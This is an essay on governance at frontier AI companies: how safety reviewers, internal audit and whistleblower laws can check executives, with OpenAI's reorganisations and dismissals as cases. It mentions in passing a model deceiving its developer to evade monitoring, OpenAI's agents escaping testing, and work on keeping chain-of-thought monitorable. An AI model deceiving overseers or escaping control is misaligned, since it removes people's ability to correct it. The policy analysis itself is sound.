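Paul Moore was head of group regulatory risk at HBOS, a British bank that needed rescuing in 2008. He told Parliament's Treasury Committee in February 2009 that in 2004 he had warned the board that the bank was growing too fast and had a dangerous sales culture. James Crosby, the chief executive, dismissed him, and the bank gave the job of group risk director to a manager whose experience, Moore said, was in sales. Moore brought a claim for unfair dismissal, which HBOS settled on terms that required him to keep quiet.

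Crosby denied that the allegations had any substance. HBOS had also asked its own auditor, KPMG, to investigate, and KPMG found in the bank's favour. Heeding Moore's warnings might not have saved HBOS anyway, because his job was regulatory compliance and the largest losses came from corporate lending. In 2013, a parliamentary commission that examined the failure of HBOS nonetheless found that the bank's central risk staff had lower status than the divisions they were supposed to control.

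European Union banking rules adopted in 2013 forbid banks from removing their head of risk without the approval of the board members who supervise management. At HBOS, such a rule would have saved Moore's job only if the directors had disagreed with Crosby, but it would have made them vote on the dismissal, and some might have asked to hear from Moore first.

The EU gives more direct protection to data protection officers, whom many organisations must appoint to monitor how they handle personal data. An employer may not dismiss or penalise the officer for doing the job, but employers rarely give the officer's work as their reason. In 2018 Leistritz, a German engineering company, dismissed its officer less than six months after the appointment, saying that it was outsourcing the work. German law was stricter than the EU rule, allowing dismissal only for a serious reason. The EU's Court of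 Justice upheld the German law in 2022, provided that it did not protect an officer who was unable to do the job.

A rule against firing the head of safety achieves little if an executive can abolish the post in a reorganisation, and AI companies reorganise often. The board should therefore have to approve any change that removes the post, gives its work to someone else or moves it under a different executive. This will annoy managers who have good reasons to reorganise, and it could keep a bad reviewer in place for too long.

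### A personal duty to refuse

In the European Union, a medicine manufacturer cannot put a batch on the market until a Qualified Person, usually a pharmacist or a scientist in a related field, has certified that it meets the legal requirements. The manufacturer may employ the Qualified Person, but they are personally responsible for the certification and risk their career if they sign for a bad batch, even when a manager tells them to.

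The Qualified Person and the data protection officer have almost opposite strengths.

| | Data protection officer | Qualified Person |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Advises and monitors, but cannot stop the organisation | The batch cannot go on sale without their certificate |
| Instructions | The employer may not instruct them on how to do their tasks | Must certify against the legal requirements, whatever the employer prefers |
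| Protection from dismissal | The employer may not dismiss them for doing the job | No special protection in the EU directive |
| Personal responsibility | None for the organisation's breaches | Authorities can suspend them for failing in their duties |
| How it fails | Managers ignore the advice | The company finds a more willing signatory |

The Qualified Person's position is clearly better for someone trying to stop a launch, but it depends on standards that AI developers don't have. A Qualified Person checks a batch against an approved specification, and if the tablets contain too much of an ingredient, there is little to argue about. Nobody has an equivalent specification for whether a model is honest. A personal duty to certify that a model is "safe" would probably drive away sensible people, or lead those who stayed to refuse to certify anything.

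A narrower certificate could still work. A named employee could certify that the model being released is the version the testers examined, that the tests required by the company's safety framework are complete, and that any override is attached. A careful person can establish these facts in a day. Anthropic's 2024 policy partly did this by requiring the Responsible Scaling Officer's approval, although the policy was the company's own and the officer had no professional licence that could be revoked.

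### Someone outside who will back the reviewer

The security staff who resisted Musk's plan for the Twitter Files could point to a federal order and to a regulator that was paying attention. Boeing's representatives in theory had the FAA behind them, but the House committee found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's urging, including over the protection of the 737 MAX's rudder cables. A Boeing employee who heard about that would have had little reason to expect the FAA's support in a dispute with their own manager.

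Moore's position was even worse because Crosby, who dismissed him, sat on the board of the Financial Services Authority, then the bank's regulator. Crosby had joined the board in January 2004. He stayed on it after the dismissal, later became deputy chairman, and resigned only when Moore's evidence became public.

AI safety staff have a few possible allies outside their companies. OpenAI has named four research organisations as embedded evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they can receive source code, training data, intermediate versions of models and access to monitoring systems, so they could corroborate a worried employee's account. METR is studying alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, so it may see the same evidence as the staff. But the evaluators work under agreements with OpenAI and cannot order it to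 do anything. Under OpenAI's plan, its own researchers are the "primary audience" for Goodfire's work, although Goodfire will also publish its findings.

A state attorney general can compel OpenAI to act, though usually only after something has gone wrong. The California Attorney General blames the Hugging Face attack on "an internal culture at OpenAI" that put growth and rapid development first. If a court agrees, the ruling will strengthen OpenAI's reviewers in future disputes, but it will come too late to help whoever was losing the arguments in June.

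An outside body is most useful if it can answer questions before a decision is made. The FAA advisers created by the 2020 Act are a decent model, because a representative can consult one without making a formal accusation. The closest equivalent for AI would be a named official at a regulator whom a company's head of safety could ask in confidence what a rule requires. Regulators would need staff who understand the models, and companies would worry that these conversations could lead to leaks or investigations.

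### Internal audit

An internal auditor can tell the board whether the people responsible for judging a model's safety followed the company's rules, but does not make that judgment. The White House Accord commits its signatories to having a team that checks their controls. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which assesses developers on their safety practices, advised Google DeepMind to set up an independent audit and appoint an executive risk officer. Jonas Schuett had earlier made the general case for internal audit in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024).

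*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem of building such a unit into choices about scope, staffing, frequency and access.

An audit could cover the model, the systems around it or the company's decision-making. An audit of the model checks whether dangerous-capability tests and safeguards work as the company thinks they do. It examines the danger most directly, but it is expensive, can delay releases and goes out of date as soon as someone finds a new way around the safeguards. An audit of systems checks controls such as access restrictions, logging and incident response. An audit of governance checks who made each decision, whether anyone overrode a reviewer and whether the board heard about it. Governance audits are the cheapest, and their findings stay current the longest.

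Governance audits can be misleading, even though they are the natural choice for executive commitments. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, the credit-reporting company. In 2017 it had documented risk registers and incident procedures, but hackers got in through a known flaw it had failed to patch. An auditor at an AI company who finds a properly signed release record should therefore also check that the model running on the servers is the one named in the record.

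A company can employ its own auditors, hire a firm, or combine the two. Its own auditors know the company and can review confidential information without it leaving the building, but outsiders may doubt that a company can audit itself impartially. A hired firm looks more independent and can start quickly, but it knows less about the technology and may also be trying to sell the company consulting work. Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent chief audit executive inside the company who brings in outside specialists for particular jobs. A company can also change its arrangement later. Monzo, a British online bank, outsourced the whole function in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

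Reviewers recruited from the safety teams have the necessary expertise, but they might have to audit controls they designed. The usual solution is a cooling-off period before they may audit their old work. In a field with few experts, that could leave no qualified reviewer available for that work for a year.

High-risk areas are normally audited once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out roughly every 110 days, so about three would appear between audits. Quarterly audits would keep up better, but each takes weeks of interviews and document requests, mostly from the same safety staff who are supposed to be testing the next model. The paper suggests annual reviews for governance, extra reviews after incidents or unexpected jumps in ability, and automated checks for controls such as monitoring. An unscheduled review takes six to eight weeks, several times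 the notice that outside testers commonly get before a release. Audits are therefore too slow to settle a dispute about an imminent launch, but the board can use them to check whether recent launches followed the rules.

Access determines how much an auditor can conclude. Policies and organisation charts show what the company intends, while procedures and system documentation show how it has designed its controls. Auditors need interviews, incident records and internal messages to find out what happens in practice, and logs and sometimes the models themselves to test the technical controls. The paper suggests using secure rooms and time-limited sessions to reduce the risk of leaks. Apollo Research, for instance, got limited access to the private reasoning of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models for a fixed period when it studied them. If the company refuses access, the auditors should state that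 they can give only limited assurance.

Gomez and colleagues are less careful with their evidence on Boeing. They cite the 737 MAX to show that procedures without operational checks can contribute to fatal accidents, but one of their two sources is an FAA page about the 737-9 after a January 2024 in-flight accident that killed nobody. Their general point still holds, since the MCAS paperwork also did not describe the system Boeing built.

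Nobody has yet measured how an audit unit of this kind affects safety at an AI developer. Experience in banking suggests that reporting to the board helps only if the auditor is willing to deliver bad news. Wells Fargo had a large internal audit department during the years when its employees opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. In January 2025 a federal bank regulator ordered the bank's former chief auditor, who contested the charges, to pay $7 million for failings that included not escalating the problem.

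OpenAI has confidentially filed for a stock-market listing, according to The Next Web, and may therefore have to create an internal audit department. The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have one, although Nasdaq does not. These departments spend most of their time on financial controls unless the board gives them other work, so the board committee would need to add safety to the audit plan.

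### Safety teams inside OpenAI's research division

OpenAI has repeatedly moved its safety specialists into other parts of the company. When it dissolved the Superalignment team in May 2024, it moved the researchers into its wider research division rather than keep them "cloistered", according to Holmes in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*. That October, according to Obsolete, it disbanded the team working on readiness for artificial general intelligence when the team's leader, Miles Brundage, resigned, and other departments took in the staff. Early in 2026 it reassigned the seven members of its Mission Alignment team. That team's job was to promote the company's stated mission, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, so it was a much looser successor to Superalignment than its name suggests.

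The largest change came in July 2026, when Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI’s head of safety systems, announced that he was leaving after a reorganisation that brought safety and research closer together. Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company* that the safety teams now answer to Mia (Amelia) Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain took over from Heidecke on an interim basis, reporting to Glaese. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that OpenAI was training models much faster, that release cycles had "come down greatly in turn", and that this had made safety work harder to coordinate.

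The next dispute was over Preparedness, the team that assessed whether models could cause catastrophic harm. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded it at the end of July and divided its work between senior staff in existing teams, with different people responsible for biological and cyber risk. On 18 August a spokesperson told the technology site TNW, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." OpenAI said it had strong research leaders for cyber, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. TNW printed the denial above the original text of *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) and admitted that it should have asked for comment first. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

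Neither account contradicts the claim that responsibility now sits with separate specialists, so the disagreement may largely be about whether specialists who share a manager still count as a team. Dylan Scandinaro, whom OpenAI had hired from Anthropic in February to run Preparedness, moved to work on AI that can improve itself. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* had still listed a head of Preparedness in July. For the Safety Advisory Group, the practical question is who now combines the separate findings into one assessment, since a model whose biology and hacking risks are each tolerable might still worry somebody who looked at both.

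Several other senior people left around the same time. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics; Joshua Achiam, the chief futurist; and Sandhini Agarwal, who was reported to be chairing the Safety Advisory Group in 2025. The departures don't prove that anyone forced out critics, but a reviewer's standing is partly personal, and a newcomer needs time to build it.

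Chen's case for the July merger is that safety staff will have "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product, and launch decisions". This is a good argument because safety staff who help plan a training run can get a dangerous method changed in an afternoon, but if they first see the finished model, they can only object to months of other people's work. TNW adds that a central risk team can become a place where people file warnings and nobody acts on them. The merged organisation has also halted work. Glaese defended holding up researchers' work after the Hugging Face breach, and Jain's team found the problems that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in October.

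Critics of the merger reply that a safety team inside research has less independence and less leverage to delay a product. The autumn's decisions are weak evidence against this because, as far as outsiders know, the leaders of research agreed that OpenAI should stop, and independence matters when they don't agree. If Jain wants to hold back a model and Glaese wants to proceed, Jain now has to go over the head of the person who presumably assesses her performance. Chen's reason for the change makes this more worrying, since with faster releases such disagreements would arise more often and have to be resolved more quickly.

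The bank study gives some support to both sides. The risk officers in its stronger banks were senior, well-paid executives who were close to the decisions, and their banks also had active board committees. Glaese's enlarged job may well give safety more weight in the company. But Glaese is responsible for both doing research and checking it, whereas a bank's chief risk officer isn't normally also in charge of making loans.

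OpenAI could resolve much of the disagreement by separating two jobs that it tends to group together as "safety". People who work on making models behave better should be inside research, because they need to change how the company trains models. People who judge whether a model is fit to release should report elsewhere, ideally to an executive who has no responsibility for research or products and has a direct line to the board committee. This separation would duplicate some work, and the reviewers would know the models less well than the people who built them. If OpenAI has only a few experts in a field such as biological weapons, it might have to move the same people between the two jobs, with a rule that nobody assesses safeguards they recently designed.

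The Future of Life Institute wants to go further and end the leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group. That change alone would give the final word to members whom the leadership appoints to one-year terms, and an executive who disliked their decisions could replace them when their terms ended. The board committee should take over the appointments first.

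## Taking an objection to the board or outside the company

Months before the Hugging Face breach, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), the New York Times reported the exchange, and twenty House Democrats cited it in an October letter to Altman. No public account shows whether the two employees took their warning any further.

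Escalation means taking an objection to a higher authority after the first decision-maker has rejected or ignored it. The table lists the usual order of steps for an employee of a large AI developer in California. Employees have the clearest legal protection when they go to a regulator and little when they go to the press.

| Step | Who receives the objection | Legal protection in California | What the employee risks |
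|---|---|---|---|
| Written objection | The executive making the commitment, with a copy to the employee's manager | Covers breaches of law and some dangers, if the recipient has authority over the employee or can investigate | A reputation for being difficult |
| Head of function | The head of safety, security or legal | The same | The head sides with the executive, and both now know who objected |
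| Internal reporting channel | Usually compliance or legal staff, sometimes through an outside hotline | The same, and safety staff can report anonymously | Colleagues guess who wrote the report |
| Board committee | Directors who don't run the company | Probably the same | Executives resent the employee for going over their heads |
| Regulator | The state attorney general or a federal authority | State law names both as protected recipients | Legal costs, a stalled career, and a dispute over any documents the employee took |
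| Public | Journalists, or anyone who reads a post | Nothing specific to AI | Dismissal, a lawsuit over confidential information, and trouble finding another job |

Employees should put objections in writing from the start, because anyone who later claims retaliation has to show that the company knew about the objection. An email sent only to a product manager in another department might not count as a protected report, because that manager may have no authority over the employee and no power to investigate. The employee can avoid this problem by also copying their own manager.

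Part-time directors need something they can act on. A good letter to a board committee includes the original objection, management's reply, and one request with a deadline, such as "please see the retest results before the release on 4 May".

Employees don't have to follow this order, since both California and the European Union let them go straight to a regulator. Raising the objection internally first gives the company a chance to fix the problem quickly, but it also warns anyone inclined to retaliate. In-house lawyers have their own reporting duties and less freedom to report outside the company.

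Employees who plan to take an objection outside the company should first see a lawyer who doesn't work for it. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or a government official solely to report a suspected violation of law. It doesn't protect them if they tell a journalist or a safety non-profit. Some employees won't yet know whether they have anything to report. In a guide to EU whistleblowing law, Koivula and Koch recommend Third Opinion, which lets AI company staff ask experts questions anonymously without disclosing confidential information.

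### What California's law protects

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act gives special protection to "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include the theft of model weights that leads to injury or property loss, a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

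SB 53 probably protects an in-house evaluator or security engineer, but probably not someone in sales. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* reads the wording as broad enough to cover most people who work on AI safety, but says a court may have to decide. The law does not protect contractors or outside evaluators, even though developers often hire them to attack their models and test for dangers.

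A covered employee can report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. An employee who has reasonable cause to believe in the danger is protected even if mistaken. But the Act sets a high threshold for catastrophic risk, and the harm must come from a single incident. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a risk of 49 deaths apparently doesn't qualify, whereas New York's whistleblower law covers significant harm to one person. A cyberattack of any size doesn't qualify either if a human directs the model to carry it out.

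Covered employees can also report violations of the Act itself, such as a misleading statement about catastrophic risk or a large developer's failure to follow its own safety framework. California's older whistleblower statute protects every employee who reports a violation of law. A salesperson who learns that the company has broken its published framework could therefore safely tell the attorney general, but would have no clear protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law.

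The California Legislature also required large developers to set up an anonymous internal channel for covered employees. The company must update the person who made the report every month, and must share reports and responses every quarter with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. Someone on a team of six may be easy to identify, and the Act does not forbid a company from trying. Covered employees can use the channel if they report in good faith, but the Act protects them from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause. An employee with an honest but poorly founded worry could therefore use the channel correctly, be identified, and have no claim under the Act if the company retaliated.

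The remedies protect employees better than the definitions do. An employee must show that a protected report probably contributed to the company's decision to punish them. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. A court can block the retaliation while the case continues, and must consider whether colleagues would otherwise be afraid to report. It can also award legal fees to an employee who wins. Under the older statute, the civil penalty is at most $10,000 per employee for each violation and goes to the employee, according to Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024). That sum is trivial for OpenAI, though damages in a lawsuit could be much larger. Employees can instead complain to the state's Labor Commissioner, normally within a year.

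Under the Act, lawful activity by the federal government does not count as a catastrophic risk. The Act also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. An OpenAI employee who objected to the Pentagon's lawful use of a model might therefore have no protection under the Act.

Protecting people who report a concern also doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene over a danger if no law has been broken.

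### Europe and Congress

The EU's 2019 Whistleblowing Directive protects more people. It covers employees, contractors, suppliers, job applicants and former staff, as well as colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation over a report. Since 2 August 2026 the directive has explicitly covered breaches of the AI Act, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. Companies with at least 50 employees must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. If an employer punishes an employee after a report, the employer must show that the punishment was unrelated to it.

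Unlike California's Act, the directive can protect an employee who goes public. The employee must usually have reported first and received no adequate response, or reasonably believe that there is imminent danger to the public interest. Koivula and Koch warn that member states have implemented this part differently, often treating public disclosure as a last resort.

The EU's AI Office also runs a reporting tool with a secure inbox, so that people can answer follow-up questions without giving their names. Anyone with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models can use it, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page. But AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, says the EU whistleblower directive protects people from retaliation only if their contracts are governed by EU law. A researcher on a Californian contract could report OpenAI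 to the AI Office but would have to rely on the office to keep their identity secret. It is also unclear whether the directive covers risks that arise only from a company's internal use of a model, such as the testing from which OpenAI's agents escaped in July.

The United States has no federal whistleblower law specifically for AI. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with bipartisan support. It would cover contractors and former employees, and would protect reports that a company had failed to respond properly to a specific danger to public safety, so an employee would not need to predict 50 casualties. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that Grassley tried in late September 2026 to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut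 that any senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November.

The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the new session begins in January. Democrats won both chambers in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the party as eager to investigate technology companies but undecided about how to handle AI. Sponsors from both parties could reintroduce the bill, though Grassley will no longer chair the Senate Judiciary Committee.

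Another federal bill could weaken California's protections. Anthropic circulated a draft in Congress that would stop states from requiring AI companies to publish safety plans or report incidents, according to Wiblin's *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*. If those duties disappeared, employees would presumably lose their protection for reporting breaches of them. Anthropic has said it will rewrite the wording on state laws, The Next Web reported in October.

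New York's attorney general, Letitia James, has invited AI workers to submit confidential complaints through an online portal, according to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push*. From 1 January 2027, a New York law will require large developers to disclose their safety measures and promptly report safety incidents, so their staff will have more kinds of violations to report.

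### Two promises that these laws may not cover

Suppose an OpenAI employee has a spreadsheet showing that safety research received 4% of the computing power covered by the 20% pledge. No law sets a computing budget for safety, and a shortfall is not a specific danger to anyone. The employee could send the spreadsheet to the California attorney general, but would struggle to name a violation. Grassley's bill probably wouldn't help either.

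Altman's September promise to give outside evaluators employee-like access raises the same problem. The November agreements gave them less access than he promised, and neither California nor the EU requires a developer to give evaluators that much.

In either case, an employee who could show that the executive knew the company would not keep the promise might have evidence of an illegal misleading statement. Without such evidence, the employee has only the company's own channels and whatever protection the company has chosen to offer.

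### The companies' own channels

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 let staff anonymously tell the Responsible Scaling Officer about possible breaches of promises made in the policy. Anthropic promised to protect them from retaliation, investigate their reports, and tell the board about substantial breaches. Complaints about the officer could go to a director instead. This exception was necessary because the officer also approved releases and might have had to investigate his own decision. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, so the process may have changed.

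OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* directs complaints about breaches of the framework to the company's general channel for raising concerns. OpenAI announced an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors in March 2024 and published its Raising Concerns Policy that October. Microsoft's 2025 framework also relies on the company's ordinary channels, which allow anonymous reports and come with a promise not to retaliate. A general hotline is easier to find and may be more independent of the people whose decision is in question, but whoever answers it may not understand why a missing evaluation matters.

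None of the three policies specifically covers a chief executive's public promises. An employee can still complain about one, but the person who receives the complaint may have no rule to judge it by.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

A reporting channel is of little use to former employees who have signed away their right to criticise the company, as OpenAI used to ask departing staff to do. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, although he stood to lose nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned.

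The news site Vox reported on the agreements in May 2024 and then published them, and OpenAI backed down within days. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to people's equity. In June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies to let staff raise concerns internally and in public without retaliation. The signatories complained that ordinary whistleblower laws cover illegal conduct, but many of the risks that worried them were legal.

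Some OpenAI employees had meanwhile complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's agreements were illegally restrictive. According to Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI*, the Washington Post revealed the complaint on 13 July. The complaint alleged that the agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities and to give up their right to a whistleblower's reward. The commission's rules prohibit companies from obstructing people who want to report securities violations, so this part of the dispute involved a possible breach of law. OpenAI replied that its policies protected employees' right to make such disclosures.

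In a letter that Senator Brian Schatz's office published that month, senators asked whether OpenAI followed the non-retaliation rules it imposed on its suppliers. Anthropic had a similar but smaller problem. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses, which the company was removing.

The agreements came out because Kokotajlo risked his money and somebody gave the documents to a reporter. The law contributed very little until later.

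### The dismissal of Korbak, Wang and Balesni

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni around the start of October 2026. Korbak and Balesni worked on keeping models' chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers) readable enough for people to monitor. Korbak was also OpenAI's technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Balesni, a founding member of Apollo Research, was trying to get AI companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning nobody could read. Wang had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute before helping run OpenAI's safety-case program, and had campaigned for slower AI development.

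Their jobs required them to talk to people outside the company, and there was already some disagreement about how much outsiders should see. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which republishes a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that Mia Glaese wanted to keep OpenAI's intellectual property from METR, while Korbak worried that METR would get too little access. METR hired Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, to help examine the logs. Korbak talked with him on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Balesni says he also sent Greenblatt a proposal on readable reasoning, after removing company secrets and getting permission to discuss it with him.

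On 1 September The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the report "confused". Within weeks OpenAI was investigating the leak, and its security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators suspected Greenblatt of passing information to the press. They found that some Signal chats with him were set to delete messages automatically. A week later, OpenAI called the three into separate meetings at 2 p.m. and fired them.

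The company gave each of them a different explanation. Korbak wrote that someone told him it was because of how he had communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong or put anything in writing. He added that "talking to METR was my job" in the post, which The Indian Express (2026) reproduces. Balesni said OpenAI told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said OpenAI accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email.

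Wang's account is the most detailed. She said the executive had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and that the IT department did not remove it when she later asked. She said her phone mixed the executive's messages with her own, so she opened a sensitive one by mistake, told the executive within minutes and asked IT again. An OpenAI spokeswoman later said that the access was not the problem. She also said that Signal was not an approved channel, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. Korbak called disappearing messages a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley.

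All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI, and Greenblatt denies being The Information's source. Korbak believes OpenAI fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and another internal council. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise of embedded auditors, to avoid developments that would make models harder to monitor, and to reaffirm that staff could raise concerns inside and outside the company. They also asked for written rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". They did not ask for their jobs back. The letter also mentions a rumoured accusation about a board-level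 memo, which they say nobody at OpenAI ever put to them.

OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It also alleged a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described. It praised the researchers' work, agreed that the industry should preserve its ability to monitor models, and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors, four of whom it named in November. It also said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

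OpenAI has not said what information the three mishandled, who received it, which written policy prohibited this, or what the further breach was. It has not said whether the board committee reviewed the evidence, before or after the dismissals. The House Democrats asked OpenAI to explain by 13 November what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why it justified firing them. OpenAI does not appear to have published any answers.

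### Aschenbrenner and Beiermeister

In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher on its Superalignment team, and his colleague Pavel Izmailov over an alleged leak. Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* noted at the time that nobody had said what they were accused of leaking.

Aschenbrenner later said that he had written a memo criticising OpenAI's security and shared it with board members, which annoyed management. He said the official reason for his dismissal was a document about preparing for advanced AI, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comments after removing anything he thought sensitive. OpenAI disagreed about what was sensitive. It also said that his security concerns did not lead to his dismissal, and disputed his description of its security.

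Tech Brew's *One exit after another* reports that OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive, in early January 2026, after she had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT and questioned the company's safeguards against child exploitation. Her case did not involve confidential information. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and that her departure was unrelated to the concerns she had raised.

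### Telling retaliation from a genuine breach

A dismissal soon after an objection is weaker evidence of retaliation than it seems. If a safety researcher objects to something about once a month, any dismissal will come within about a month of an objection, whatever the reason for it. Safety researchers also handle some of a company's most valuable secrets and often have good reasons to talk to outsiders, so they have more chances than most employees to break confidentiality rules.

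OpenAI might be telling the truth but be unable to show it. Publishing the leaked information would make the leak worse, and publicly accusing former employees of misconduct risks a defamation suit. But a company that wanted to get rid of critics would give the same reasons for staying silent. thezvi thinks most outsiders who discussed the October dismissals believed the researchers, largely because of OpenAI's record. That record is a fair reason for suspicion but doesn't show what happened in this case.

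An employer can also use a real breach as a pretext for retaliation. If half the research division used Signal with outside collaborators and OpenAI fired only three people who had criticised it, the rule might be genuine, but the choice of whom to punish would still look like retaliation. Outsiders would need to know how the company treated others who did the same thing. Californian employers don't normally have to give a reason for firing someone, because they can end most jobs "with or without cause" (ALFA International, *California*, 2024).

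A lawsuit could bring out much of this evidence. The three researchers were probably covered employees, and their warnings to managers about losing the ability to monitor models may count as protected reports. If a court found that those warnings contributed to the dismissals, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have fired them anyway. Their conversations with METR and Greenblatt are harder to protect, because neither is a government authority or a manager. California's older whistleblower statute also does not stop employers from punishing people who breach trade-secret confidentiality, according to Justia's *2021 California Code* (2021). The new Act's section on catastrophic risk has no such exception, but it protects only reports to the recipients it lists.

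Better records could have settled some of these disputes without a court:

- written permission for each outside collaboration, listing the people, subjects and messaging apps it covers
- a dated copy of each safety objection, stored where the employee's managers cannot delete it
- written reasons for a proposed dismissal, with time for the employee to answer them
- a confidential log of earlier breaches and how the company punished them

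Written permission would have helped Balesni if his account is right, and OpenAI if it isn't. Anthropic's recent agreement with METR partly meets this need, since it lists subjects employees should not discuss, including model architectures. Wang's requests to the IT department should already exist as dated tickets, which an independent person could check in an hour. Disappearing messages are a problem for everyone, because they could have hidden a leak or destroyed the proof that there wasn't one.

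Someone outside management still has to read the records, so the board committee could appoint a retired judge or an employment lawyer whenever the company wants to dismiss a safety reviewer for misconduct. That person would see the confidential material and hear from the employee. They would then publish a short statement, which would not have to reveal any secrets, on whether the breach happened, whether the company had dismissed others for something similar, and whether those who made the decision knew about the employee's objections.

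An outside investigation won't persuade many people if staff can't give information confidentially, if the chief executive chooses the investigator, or if the investigator hears only from the security team. During WilmerHale's 2024 investigation of Altman, OpenAI staff had no confidential way to give the firm information, according to a Washington Post report cited in Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*.

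A company can immediately cut off a suspected leaker's access and keep paying their salary until the review is over. This answers the objection companies will raise, that they can't leave the person at work for a month while a judge reads chat logs. If the suspicion turns out to be right, the company has lost a month's pay.

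## What staff achieve by acting together or resigning

OpenAI kept operating after it dismissed three safety researchers in one afternoon. In November 2023, 747 of its 770 employees threatened to quit, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), and the company could hardly have kept operating without them. Staff who have no decision right over a commitment may still have power over it, because executives depend on them to build what was promised.

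Staff have power mainly because their skills are scarce. Few people know how to train a frontier model or diagnose its problems, and a rival will often hire them within weeks, so managers have reason to believe their threats to leave. Researchers also have public credibility, since a senator who can't judge a model will listen to someone who helped make it. Both advantages may shrink as AI takes over more of their work.

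The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of how people use this power in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When an organisation gets worse, its members or customers can leave (exit) or complain to someone who can fix the problem (voice). The two can work against each other. The Conference Board's *Exit, Voice, and Albert O. Hirschman* retells his example of Nigeria's railways, which performed badly despite competition from trucks. The businesses with the most cargo, and the most reason to complain, had switched to trucks. The railways' managers had state subsidies and didn't much mind losing the revenue, so nobody was left to make them improve.

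The first safety researcher to quit an AI developer over a bad launch is probably the one who would have objected to the next one. But managers listen more carefully to people who might leave, so a threat to resign usually has the most influence before anyone carries it out.

| Case | Demand | Who joined | What followed, and when | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, Google, 2018 | Cancel a military drone contract and never build warfare technology | About 4,000 signers; about a dozen resigned | Google decided against renewal about three months after the contract became public | Press coverage and a letter from academics |
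| OpenAI staff letter, November 2023 | Reinstate Altman and replace the board | 747 of 770 employees | Altman's return, agreed the next day | Pressure from investors and Microsoft's job offers |
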